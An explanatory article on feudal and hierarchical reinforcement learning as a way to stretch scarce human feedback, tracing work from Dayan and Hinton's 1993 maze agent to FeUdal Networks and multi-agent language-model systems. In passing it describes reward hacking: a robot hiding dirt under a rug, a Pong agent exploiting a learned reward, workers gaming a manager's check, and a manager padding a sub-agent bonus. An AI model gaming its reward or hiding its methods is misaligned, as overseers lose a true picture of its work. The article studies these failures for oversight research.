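# Feudal and hierarchical reinforcement learning as a way to supervise AI with little human feedback

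## How a feudal hierarchy learns: Dayan and Hinton's 1993 scheme

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise its reward. For many tasks, a person has to judge what the agent did to determine the reward, and nobody has time to judge everything. Feudal reinforcement learning organises the agent as a hierarchy. A manager sets tasks for the level below it and rewards that level for carrying them out, so a worker can learn from its manager's reward alone. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the scheme in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993) to make learning faster. The idea that it could also help ration human judgment came later.

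Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of supervising AI well when humans cannot check everything it does. According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield's *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and co-authors used the term in 2016 for making good use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and co-authors later used it, in 2022, for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also counts smaller models and groups of imperfect evaluators as possible overseers.

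Feudal learning is mainly relevant to the 2016 sense, a shortage of human attention, and that shortage has become acute. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume to overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too hard for an expert to follow.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number as reward, and enters a new state. Its policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

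To improve, the agent has to work out which of its earlier decisions best explain the result it got. This problem, called credit assignment, is hardest when reward is sparse, meaning so rare that most actions get no direct signal. One response is hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a higher level chooses subtasks and a lower level carries them out. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues explain in *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) that an agent can find the source of an outcome more easily by reviewing a handful of large decisions than by reviewing every small step.

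Dayan and Hinton built their hierarchy out of Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The number estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Each step corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

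Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one that includes one more step of experience.

In a maze with a reward only at the exit, an agent whose value table starts at zero wanders without guidance until it happens to reach the exit. That success corrects only the entry for the final step. On a later run the value spreads back one more square, and so on towards the start, which takes a very long time in a large maze.

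### Managers, workers and orders

A feudal agent consists of learning modules stacked in levels. Only the lowest level can act on the world; every level above it acts by giving orders. A manager could in principle also choose among several workers, but Dayan and Hinton study the case with a single possible worker in each situation, so a manager's whole decision is which task to set. One round between a manager and its worker runs like this:

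1. The manager observes the state, at the level of detail that its own choices require, and picks a task.
2. The task becomes part of the worker's state. The worker's table therefore has a separate entry for each combination of situation, order and action.
3. Control passes to the worker. It acts, or sets tasks for a level below it, until the state changes at the manager's level of detail.
4. The manager rewards or punishes the worker according to whether the change is the one it ordered.

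Later writers call such payments synthetic reward, since neither a human nor the environment supplies them.

An order is at first a meaningless label to the worker, and nobody has to explain it. The worker learns which actions earn reward when that label is present, and after training the label means whatever it leads the worker to do. The designer still has to supply the labels. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the commands and their reward rules are in place before learning starts. Dayan and Hinton suggest a looser version in which managers remember the changes of state they have seen and set those as goals.

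Under a rule called reward hiding, a manager must reward its worker for obeying, whether or not obedience serves the larger goal. Suppose a manager orders its worker into the southern part of a maze when the exit lies in the east. The worker earns a reward for going south, even though the order was a mistake, and gets nothing if it disobeys and finds the exit.

Under this rule, a worker learns how to go south while its manager, which is rewarded by the level above, learns whether going south was a good idea. Low-level workers can therefore become quite competent before the system has reached its top-level goal even once. This makes the design attractive when outside reward is scarce.

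The companion rule, information hiding, limits what each level can see. A worker knows its own order but not the larger task its manager is trying to complete. A manager does not see how the level below carried out its task, though it still needs to know when the task is done and roughly what it cost the system. Hiding the rest keeps the tables small. Dayan and Hinton concede that a better-informed worker could sometimes take a useful shortcut around its manager, but if every worker knew everything, each would need a table as large as the whole problem.

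### One order, from top to bottom

The demonstration uses a grid maze with a U-shaped barrier and a goal that the agent must initially locate. Dayan and Hinton divide the maze into quarters, divide each quarter into quarters, and continue down to single squares. The 8-by-8 maze they illustrate has four levels: the whole maze, 4 quarters, 16 smaller areas and 64 squares. Every area larger than a single square has its own manager.

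There are five possible orders. Four are to move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring area. The fifth, written as an asterisk, is for the lower levels to search for the goal within the agent's current area. Searching is the only option for the maze as a whole, because there is nowhere else to go, and moving is the only option for a single square, because the agent moves one whole square at a time.

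Suppose the agent is in one of the quarters, two steps from its southern border, and the top manager orders it south. The manager of that quarter compares its options by the total length of the path to either of the two smaller areas just across the border, and also picks south. That choice becomes part of the state one level down, where the manager of the agent's small area picks a move to the next square, again south. The agent's first step changes only the square it is in, so only the table of single-square moves is corrected. The second step takes it into a new square, small area and quarter at once, all as ordered, so the tables at all three levels change.

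At every level the agent favours the options with the best current estimates but sometimes tries others, so an untrained worker will often go the wrong way. A manager therefore updates its table only if all the levels beneath it carried out their orders. If the top manager orders east but the agent accidentally drifts south and lands on the goal, crediting the order would teach the manager that the goal lies east. Dayan and Hinton write that managers should learn only from the "honest labour" of their workers. Some orders are impossible, such as a search for the goal in a quarter that does not contain it, so the system needs a time-out for them.

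The restriction also makes the hierarchy learn strictly from the bottom up at first, because managers have little to learn from until their workers obey. After a while the highest levels, which have far fewer states to learn about, begin to choose well too.

### The maze test

In their main test, Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with ordinary one-step Q-learning on a maze of 32 by 32 squares for about 500 learning iterations. They measured how many steps the agent needed to reach the goal, averaged over all possible test locations.

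The feudal system learned more slowly at first than the system it was compared with. Many of its early actions were wasted because they did not carry out the orders from above, and it had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or search in the wrong places. Later it learned much faster, because a manager that had learned which distant part of the maze held the goal could send the agent straight there. Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal and saw a similar pattern. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old location, but its lower levels already knew how to get around the maze. On mazes of different sizes, the feudal system seemed to overtake the other system sooner as the task became more complex.

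The finished policy had flaws. For example, at one square the agent preferred north when south was better, because of how the maze was divided into quarters. Dayan and Hinton also warn that they made little effort to optimise the learning parameters, so the learning curves should be read with caution. The test covers one kind of task and one rival algorithm, and a maze is unusually easy to divide into quarters, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

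Manenti and Iannelli (2025) report a similar result in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a two-level feudal agent on a small grid and then moved the goal to another room. The pretrained agent learned the new goal in about 6,800 episodes, roughly 21% fewer than the 8,600 or so needed by an agent that started from scratch. Pretraining ran for 5,000 episodes, although the agent had mastered the first goal after about 900. The saving is therefore useful mostly when the agent has to learn the first goal anyway.

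Their tests also provide evidence against strict reward hiding, because the worker learned faster when it received a share of the environment's reward on top of its manager's. Providing that share is easy when outside reward is plentiful, but when it is scarce, doing so uses the outside reward that the hierarchy was supposed to save.

### Where the scheme breaks down

The method depends on a plausible division of the task, preferably one that the problem itself suggests. Unlike mazes, most problems do not suggest one. More than thirty years later, Klissarov and colleagues still treat discovering good subtasks as a major open challenge. They warn that a poorly matched hierarchy can slow learning or lead to worse policies, and that finding a good one can take more experience and computation than solving the problem without a hierarchy.

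Obedience also has a disadvantage, because each worker must learn to perform every task its manager might set, including tasks that turn out to be useless. Dayan and Hinton therefore expect the scheme to help mainly where the tasks can change.

Dayan and Hinton are more concerned that information hiding can violate Q-learning's assumption that the state the learner sees contains everything that matters for what happens next. A manager that sees only which quarter the agent occupies cannot tell which side of a wall the agent is on, and the right order may depend on that. They accept that this can make a problem insoluble, and suggest adding a method by Moore and Atkeson that detects such cases and switches to a finer view.

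It was also unclear whether feudal learning would converge. Watkins and Dayan had shown that ordinary Q-learning converges to the correct values, but AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that the outcome of a manager's order changes as the worker gets better at carrying it out. Early in training, a sensible order can look bad because the worker carried it out poorly.

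The article summarises a proof by Carvalho, Melo and Santos, in *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), that a manager's Q-learning converges with probability 1 as long as the worker's policy converges and the manager keeps trying every order in every state. Their model assumes that the orders do not affect how the worker's own learning problem unfolds. Manenti and Iannelli instead let each level influence the other. Their proof requires, among other things, that the manager's learning updates become ever smaller relative to the worker's, so that the worker learns under a nearly fixed manager. In their grid tests, speeding up the manager's learning helped up to a point, beyond which the agent no longer reached the best policy.

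Both guarantees are proved only for finite tables, not for the neural networks of later systems such as DeepMind's FeUdal Networks (2017). Both proofs also assume that the manager sees the full state, so they don't cover the case that worried Dayan and Hinton, where the upper levels see too little. A manager that converges has found the best orders for the worker it has, but the best behaviour overall may require tasks that aren't on the menu.

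Dayan and Hinton do not discuss human supervision in their 1993 paper. The outside reward comes automatically from the maze, and the aim is to find the goal after less practice. They compare their scheme with animal psychology, replacing a single external schedule of reinforcement with a rat whose mind is "a hierarchy of little Skinners", after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Amodei and co-authors made the connection to scarce human reward in 2016.

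## The 2016 argument that a hierarchy could stretch scarce human reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harm from machine learning systems. One is scalable oversight, where the designer has some way to recognise a good result but lacks the resources to check often enough.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, training would reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. That would take too long to do for every training run, so the designer relies on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can do well on these signals and still fail the inspection, for example by hiding a mess under the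 rug. It can also throw away things that people want, such as a stray phone, along with trash such as candy wrappers. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would expose that mistake, but the robot can't ask about every object it picks up.

### Learning from a few rewards

The main framework that Amodei and colleagues propose is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes (complete attempts at the task), but its performance on every episode still counts. The episodes with visible rewards may be chosen at random, or the agent may request rewards where it would learn the most from them. Amodei and colleagues find the second version more interesting.

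The simplest method is to ignore every unscored episode, which makes learning very slow. The challenge is to use those episodes too and learn almost as quickly as if a person had scored everything. One way is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions in place of the missing scores. Another is to use the unscored episodes to learn how the environment responds to actions, which requires no reward.

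The cleaning robot might discover that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation well, and later that checking for visible dirt is an easier but rougher guide. Amodei and colleagues think this could encourage the robot to be open about what it has done. If it hid a mess under the rug, the user's reaction would no longer match the real reward, and the robot would lose a useful guide. This argument works only if the detailed evaluation includes checking under the rug.

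The 2016 paper suggests starting with a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with reward on a random 10% of episodes. Researchers are still working on the version in which the learner chooses what to have scored. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) start from a fixed record of past behaviour that contains no rewards, and ask which few steps are worth scoring. Their method fits a reward model to the scores it has, then requests a score for a step where the model is uncertain and from which the agent can reach states that look valuable. With few labels, it performed nearly as well as with full feedback in a variety of domains.

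### The hierarchical proposal

Amodei and colleagues list two alternatives to semi-supervised learning. In distant supervision, people give hints about the system's decisions in bulk, for example by telling a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average. The other alternative is hierarchical reinforcement learning, which gets three short paragraphs and a footnote. The argument runs as follows:

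1. The top-level agent makes relatively few choices. Each one is abstract and covers a long stretch of time, and the agent's reward covers similarly long stretches.
2. The top-level agent does not have to learn how to carry out its choices in detail, so it may be able to learn from very sparse reward.
3. It delegates each choice to a worker and gives the worker synthetic reward for completing the task correctly. Workers can delegate in the same way, down to the level that acts on the world.
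4. The workers therefore get a dense signal, however rarely the human's reward reaches the top.

Amodei and colleagues conclude that a successful approach to hierarchical reinforcement learning "might naturally facilitate scalable oversight". They call the idea particularly promising, especially in combination with neural networks. They did not test it, and the experiments they suggest for scalable oversight all concern semi-supervised learning.

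Suppose an episode of 10,000 actions ends with a single score from a human. A flat learner (one without a hierarchy) has to work out which of those actions earned the score. In a two-level hierarchy, the manager could instead make 100 decisions, each setting a worker a task that lasts 100 actions.

| Learner | Choices per episode | Rewards per episode | Source of reward | Choices per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
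| Flat learner | 10,000 | 1 | Human | 10,000 |
| Manager | 100 | 1 | Human | 100 |
| Workers | 10,000 | 100 | Manager | 100 |

The hierarchy makes credit assignment easier at both levels because no learner has to divide one reward among more than 100 choices. But the human still gives one score per episode, as with the flat learner, so the hierarchy saves human time only if it needs fewer episodes. If it needs 200 and the flat learner needs 2,000, it saves 90% of the human's time.

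A hierarchy might need less human feedback, for one reason, because its workers can practise in episodes that the human doesn't score. In 1,000 such episodes, they would collect 100,000 synthetic rewards without taking any of the human's time. It is then better for the human to score later episodes, when the workers are competent enough for a score to reflect the manager's orders.

### When a hierarchy needs fewer episodes

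Theory gives some support to the hope that a hierarchy needs fewer episodes, under fairly strict conditions. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, give what they believe is the first explicit bound on the number of episodes needed when manager and workers learn together. Consider a building with M rooms that all work the same way, S positions in each room, A possible actions and N steps in an episode. For tasks with a goal to reach and sparse reward, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of episodes that guarantees a result within ε of the best is of the order of:

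- M × S × A × N² / ε² for a comparable flat algorithm
- S × A × N² / ε² for the hierarchy

The factor M disappears because what a worker learns in one room applies in all of them. These upper bounds compare what each algorithm can guarantee, and "best" for the hierarchy means the best that its set of subtasks allows. Tests on small grid worlds also favored the hierarchical algorithm. The number of episodes before it could stop grew roughly with the square root of the number of rooms, while the flat algorithm became too slow to run at 11 by 11 rooms.

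Jonsson and colleagues assume that the learner is given the rewards in advance, so it uses its episodes to learn how its environment works. Their result therefore shows that a hierarchy can reduce the exploration needed. The assumption about rewards matters for oversight because the bound does not cover the further problem of using a human's scores to learn what the human wants.

The choice of subtasks also matters. *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning* (2024) finds that a hierarchy has an advantage when the manager has far fewer subtasks to choose from than there are basic actions, and each subtask lasts long enough to shorten the manager's planning considerably. But a hierarchy needs more data than a flat learner if its subtasks have to cover every possible sequence of basic actions, according to *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned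 Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Four actions and subtasks of only five steps give 1,024 possible sequences.

### Who checks the workers

Even if the hierarchy cuts the number of scores from 2,000 to 200, those 200 still have to be right, and each covers a whole episode, which may be the hardest thing to judge. Someone who cannot tell a sound bridge design from a dangerous one will judge 200 designs no more reliably than 2,000. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argued in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not grow as AI improves. The 2016 proposal addresses the shortage of scores but not this limit. Yan and Lipton later built a theory for humans who can judge only short outputs in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

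The manager also needs to judge the worker's results well. This was easy in Dayan and Hinton's maze, where the manager only had to check whether the agent had entered the southern quarter. There is no such test for "clean the kitchen". Amodei and colleagues say that the synthetic reward should represent correct completion of the task, which assumes that the manager can recognise it. If the manager only looks for visible dirt, a worker can earn full reward by covering the dirt up. This is the same failure that made easily obtained signals a problem, now one level further down the hierarchy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which training against a simplified stand-in for the real aim leaves a persistent gap between the two.

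Even a small error in the synthetic reward can matter a lot. Jonsson and colleagues describe a subtask with two possible endings, worth 1 and 0.99 to the worker. A worker that always reaches the second ending earns almost the maximum reward, but it leaves the manager in a completely different state from the intended one. Their guarantee assumes that such cases don't occur.

A careful human inspection might well find the dirt under the rug, but with reward hiding, only the manager receives the resulting low score. The manager can learn to stop giving that order, but the worker has no reason to change how it cleans because it earns its reward for satisfying the manager.

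Harmful methods raise a similar problem. Suppose a worker is told to clear the desks and throws a phone in the bin along with the wrappers. Reward hiding requires the manager to reward the worker because the desks are clear. Information hiding keeps the manager from seeing how the worker cleared them, and a human who judges the finished office sees only clear desks. The designer could extend the order to protect people's belongings, but the manager would then have to observe more of the worker's behaviour to check. Each such check gives up some of the simplicity that makes the hierarchy quick to learn.

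Amodei and colleagues note in a footnote that sub-agents may not serve the top-level agent's real goals, much as a human may worry that the top-level agent does not serve the human's. They call this an "intriguing analogy" and suggest that the parallels between hierarchical reinforcement learning and the safety problem may be worth studying. The proposal saves the human time by moving most of the judging to a manager, which is software and can check 100 tasks in every episode. How safe this is depends on whether the manager judges well, and the 2016 argument includes no method for ensuring that it does.

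### Learning the reward from human comparisons

A year later, two of the same authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, pursued the same goal with a flat agent instead of a hierarchy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained the agent with a reward function learned from human judgments. This resembles reward prediction in the semi-supervised framework, except that people compare pairs of short clips instead of giving scores.

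Three processes run side by side. The agent practises and tries to maximise the predicted reward. A person watches pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit the choices so far. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the model gives the probability that the person prefers the first as:

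P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities match the person's choices as closely as possible. The agent then has a reward for every step, as a worker in a hierarchy might, but the reward comes from human judgment instead of a manager's definition of the task.

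The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. On simulated robotics tasks, it nearly matched ordinary training with the true reward after 700 human comparisons. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent improved substantially on most of the seven games and matched or beat ordinary training on some. On Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. Each experiment with human feedback took people between 30 minutes and 5 hours. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing.

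Agents could also exploit the learned reward. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes. If a manager judged its workers by a fixed test, they could presumably exploit it in the same way.

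*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed combining the two routes. People would give both high-level and low-level feedback, and a reward model at each level would train the matching level of the agent. For an AI that writes a fantasy novel, low-level feedback would cover spelling, fluency and tone, while high-level feedback would cover plot and character. The workers' reward would then be based on human judgment, but people would have to give feedback at every level.

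The 2017 method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard part of training language models. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe a reward model as central to the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that newer reasoning models still use large amounts of human feedback alongside rewards that a computer can check.

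## FeUdal Networks and later systems that train managers and workers

Amodei and co-authors had thought hierarchical learning especially promising when combined with neural networks, and DeepMind then built such a combination. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with one manager and one worker that learns to play Atari games from the screen. The manager generates its own orders, which removes a limitation of the 1993 scheme, where the designer had to supply the list of possible orders.

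### How the network learns

At every step of the game, the agent does the following:

1. A shared vision network turns the screen into a list of numbers that both levels use.
2. The manager turns those numbers into its own summary of the situation, which is a point in a space that it learns during training. It then outputs a goal, which is a direction in that space.
3. The worker adds up the last ten goals, combines them with its own reading of the screen, and produces a probability for each possible action.

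The goals are directions because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many states. In the submarine game Seaquest, one learned goal made the worker swim up for air.

The worker earns synthetic reward for moving the way the manager pointed:

reward at step t = (1/c) × Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), summed over i = 1 to c

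Here s is the manager's summary of the situation, g is the goal, and c is 10. For each of the last ten steps, the formula uses cosine similarity to compare the goal set at that step with the change in the state since then. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the goal in a two-dimensional space is (1, 0) and the state changes by (3, 4). Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives 3. The goal has length 1 and the change has length 5, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. A change of (6, 8) would also give 0.6, because the similarity depends only on direction. The worker's reward is the average of ten such similarities.

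The manager learns from the game's reward through a different rule:

change in goal ∝ (R − V) × ∇ cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)

R is the total reward that followed, with later rewards discounted, and V is the total the manager had predicted. The gradient, ∇, is the adjustment to the manager's network that would raise the similarity fastest. If the agent moved by (3, 4) over ten steps and did better than predicted, the goal (1, 0) turns towards (0.6, 0.8), the direction of that move. If the agent did worse, the goal turns away from that direction.

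The manager therefore learns from where the agent went, even if the worker did not follow the manager's goal. Dayan and Hinton's managers did not learn from such cases. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that their own rule is a good approximation once the worker has learned to follow goals, because the agent then moves in close to the direction the manager set.

No gradient passes from the worker to the manager. Engineers would normally train the whole network as one piece, adjusting the goals in whatever way improved the worker's actions. The goals would then be internal numbers with no meaning of their own, rather than directions for the worker to move in. Vezhnevets and colleagues tested a version trained this way, without the reward for following goals, and it did significantly worse.

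### The results of 2017

The comparison agent was flat. It used an LSTM, a type of neural network with a memory, and had about as many parameters as the hierarchy.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with deadly traps and sparse rewards, the player has to fetch a key and open a door to leave the first room. The hierarchy solved that room in fewer than 200 epochs, each of a million observations. The LSTM agent needed more than 300 and then made no progress until about epoch 900. The hierarchy then explored several other rooms and scored up to 2,600 points. Two of the goals it learned in the first room led to the ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had chosen by hand as subgoals. In this game, the manager also gave distant rewards more weight than the LSTM agent did, so the hierarchy may not explain the whole difference.

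On Frostbite, the best hierarchical agent outscored all the others by a factor of seven. The hierarchical agent also scored clearly higher on Ms. Pac-Man, Amidar and Gravitar, and it learned faster on memory tasks in a 3D maze. The LSTM agent scored higher on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that Seaquest and Breakout mostly require pursuing immediate rewards, which leaves a manager little to contribute.

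The FeUdal Networks paper reports 100 experiments per method with randomly drawn settings, and its learning curves average the five runs with the best final scores. Both methods were treated this way, so the selection does not obviously favour the hierarchy, but the curves show what a well-tuned agent can do rather than how a typical run turns out. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* that the official code is unreleased and that they could find no independent version that reproduced the results.

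### The worker also saw the score

The most important detail for supervision is that Vezhnevets and colleagues relaxed reward hiding, the rule that a worker earns reward only for obeying its manager. Their worker maximises the game's reward plus α times its reward for following goals, where α is a number between 0 and 1. They also tested a "purely feudal" version, whose worker learned from the manager's reward alone. This version did better than their other altered versions but worse than the full system. Manenti and Iannelli later found a similar pattern in grid tests.

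This weakens the case that feudal training saves human feedback, because a worker that also relies on the outside reward would lose part of its signal in episodes that nobody scored. The purely feudal version still learned without that reward, so losing it might be acceptable when human scores are expensive, but the experiments do not measure that tradeoff.

The game automatically gave the agent the correct reward at each of hundreds of millions of training steps, even if that reward was usually zero. Montezuma's Revenge therefore tests learning from sparse reward. Scarce feedback is a different problem, because good events may happen when nobody is there to score them. To test the 2016 argument, researchers would show both agents the score in only a small share of episodes and count how many scored episodes each one needed.

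### Game-playing agents since then

Even in 2017, 2,600 points was not the record for Montezuma's Revenge. A flat agent in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) had averaged 3,439 points after 100 million frames, with the help of a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Flat agents then improved quickly:

- Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, rewarded their agent for reaching places where a neural network made poor predictions, which are mostly places it has rarely seen. It beat the average human and often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.
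- The agent in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) scored 74,500 points after training on one demonstration worth 71,500. It mostly repeated the demonstrator's game, and its average fell to 8,400 when it took random actions with a probability of 1%.
- Go-Explore, the system in *First return, then explore* (2020), far exceeded the human world record of 1.2 million. Its developers first had to fix a bug that turned any score above a million into a huge penalty. No earlier agent had scored enough to trigger it.

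Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the novelty bonus without the game's reward. In four of five runs with the best setting, the agent scored 6,700 points in its best game. Like synthetic reward, a novelty bonus is a dense signal that requires no human time, but it does not need a manager. The hierarchy's advantage over a plain LSTM agent therefore does not show that a hierarchy is the best way to cope with sparse reward.

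*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, a hierarchical agent that achieved the best results on ten especially hard Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience. Its largest gains came on games that require long exploration, including Montezuma's Revenge. Wayfarer discovers its own skills by finding features of its experience that change slowly, such as which region of the game it is in, and rewarding one skill for increasing each feature and another for decreasing it. A main network learns from the game's reward when to use a skill and when to choose an ordinary action. It appears to favour skills at the edge of what it has learned, and ordinary actions once an area becomes familiar.

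Henaff and colleagues made hierarchical training at least 35 times faster than the earlier hierarchical methods they measured. That let them train agents for 30 billion steps on NetHack, a dungeon game in which a successful attempt can last 100,000 steps. They compared four agents:

| Agent | Reward | Result on NetHack |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Game score | Baseline |
| Flat | Game score and health | About the same as the baseline |
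| Hierarchical | Game score at both levels | About the same as the baseline |
| Hierarchical | Game score for the manager; one skill for score and one for health | Clearly better, and still improving at the end |

The result makes sense because agents lose health when they fight. A flat agent with a reward for health learns to avoid fights, even when winning them would bring more points. The fourth agent keeps healing as a separate skill, and its manager can learn when healing is useful. In a smaller test, where the agent has to retreat from a horde of zombies to recover, the other agents stopped improving at about five kills, while the fourth agent kept improving.

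Henaff and colleagues conclude that some hard problems need both a hierarchy and good rewards for the subtasks. For those problems, the 2016 argument depends on someone providing the rewards. In the NetHack test, the researchers wrote them by hand. A variant that learned most of its skill rewards automatically was slower but eventually performed about as well on two small tests.

Neither agent strictly follows reward hiding. One of the NetHack skills learns directly from the score, and Wayfarer's main network uses the game's reward to learn which individual actions to take.

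### Rewarding a team

When several workers act at once, the designer also has to decide how to divide the reward among them. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Ahilan and Dayan (2019) stay closest to the 1993 scheme, which Dayan co-wrote. Two later systems apply the idea of a manager to language models. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a model that learned to delegate. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) train a whole organisation of agents together.

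| System | Manager's reward | Workers' reward |
|---|---|---|
| FeUdal Networks | Game reward | Following the manager's goals, plus game reward |
| Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies | Task reward | Reaching the manager's subgoals, minus collision penalties |
| Kimi K2.5 | Task outcome, plus temporary bonuses | None, since they do not learn |
| Avalon-M1 | The team's total reward | The same total |

In Ahilan and Dayan's main test, a speaker can see which landmark is the target but cannot move, and a listener can move but does not know the target. Under a shared reward, both would earn more the closer the listener got to the target. Ahilan and Dayan made the speaker the manager and gave that reward only to the speaker. The listener earned reward for approaching whichever landmark the speaker named, even if it was the wrong one, so the listener could learn before the speaker did.

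With three landmarks, the hierarchy did no better than the strongest shared-reward method and took longer to learn, but it did better than that method on larger tasks. With 12 landmarks, its final reward was −7.8, against −16.0 for the shared-reward method (closer to zero is better). With five listeners and six landmarks, the figures were −7.2 and −18.5. These gains depend on a good set of subgoals, and the researchers supplied both the subgoals and the rule for rewarding each one. Training also ran for 100,000 episodes with automatic reward, so the experiment did not test learning from scarce feedback either.

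In a second test, three workers had to cover three targets without bumping into each other. The workers were penalised for collisions, and the manager's reward depended only on the targets. The hierarchy covered more than twice as many targets as the strongest shared-reward method, and the agents trained on shared reward collided over four times as often. This suggests penalising the cleaning robot directly for harmful methods, such as throwing away a phone, so that the manager does not have to watch for them. The penalty requires a way to detect the harm, and although a simulator can easily report a collision, an office has no automatic way to report a lost phone.

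### Training only the manager

Kimi K2.5 splits a large task among sub-agents that work in parallel. According to Kimi's launch announcement, it can direct up to 100 of them over as many as 1,500 coordinated steps. The sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot trains only the manager, which it calls the orchestrator.

Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing them, unclear credit and unstable training. A correct final answer does not prove that every sub-agent did its job well, and a wrong one does not prove that they all failed. With frozen workers, the manager can treat their answers as part of its environment and learn only how to delegate. Its reward has three parts:

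reward = λ₁ × (creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first part is a bonus for starting sub-agents, since the manager otherwise tends to do everything itself. This bonus allows reward hacking, because the manager can earn it by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The second part counters this by rewarding subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so by the end the manager is rewarded only for the result. On broad search tasks, delegation raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0% and cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5.

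This is half of a feudal system because the manager learns from the outcome, as proposed in the 2016 argument, but does not train its workers. Since the workers are frozen, they cannot learn to exploit the manager's checks, but they also keep any faults they started with.

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer coding tools that run several agents at once, but as of May 2026 neither company had disclosed in its public documents whether it trains the agents to coordinate.

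### One reward for everyone

Avalon-M1 does the opposite of reward hiding by giving every agent's output the same credit for the team's total reward. Zarov and colleagues do not try to estimate each agent's contribution. A chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists, which communicate on a message board, and all of the agents run on the same 120-billion-parameter model.

They found this was enough for the organisation to learn. Its average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training. On software-building tasks, the share of specialists hired to lead others rose from about 1% to 11%, although training did not explicitly reward hiring middle managers. However, the harness imposed a chief executive from the start, and training penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed.

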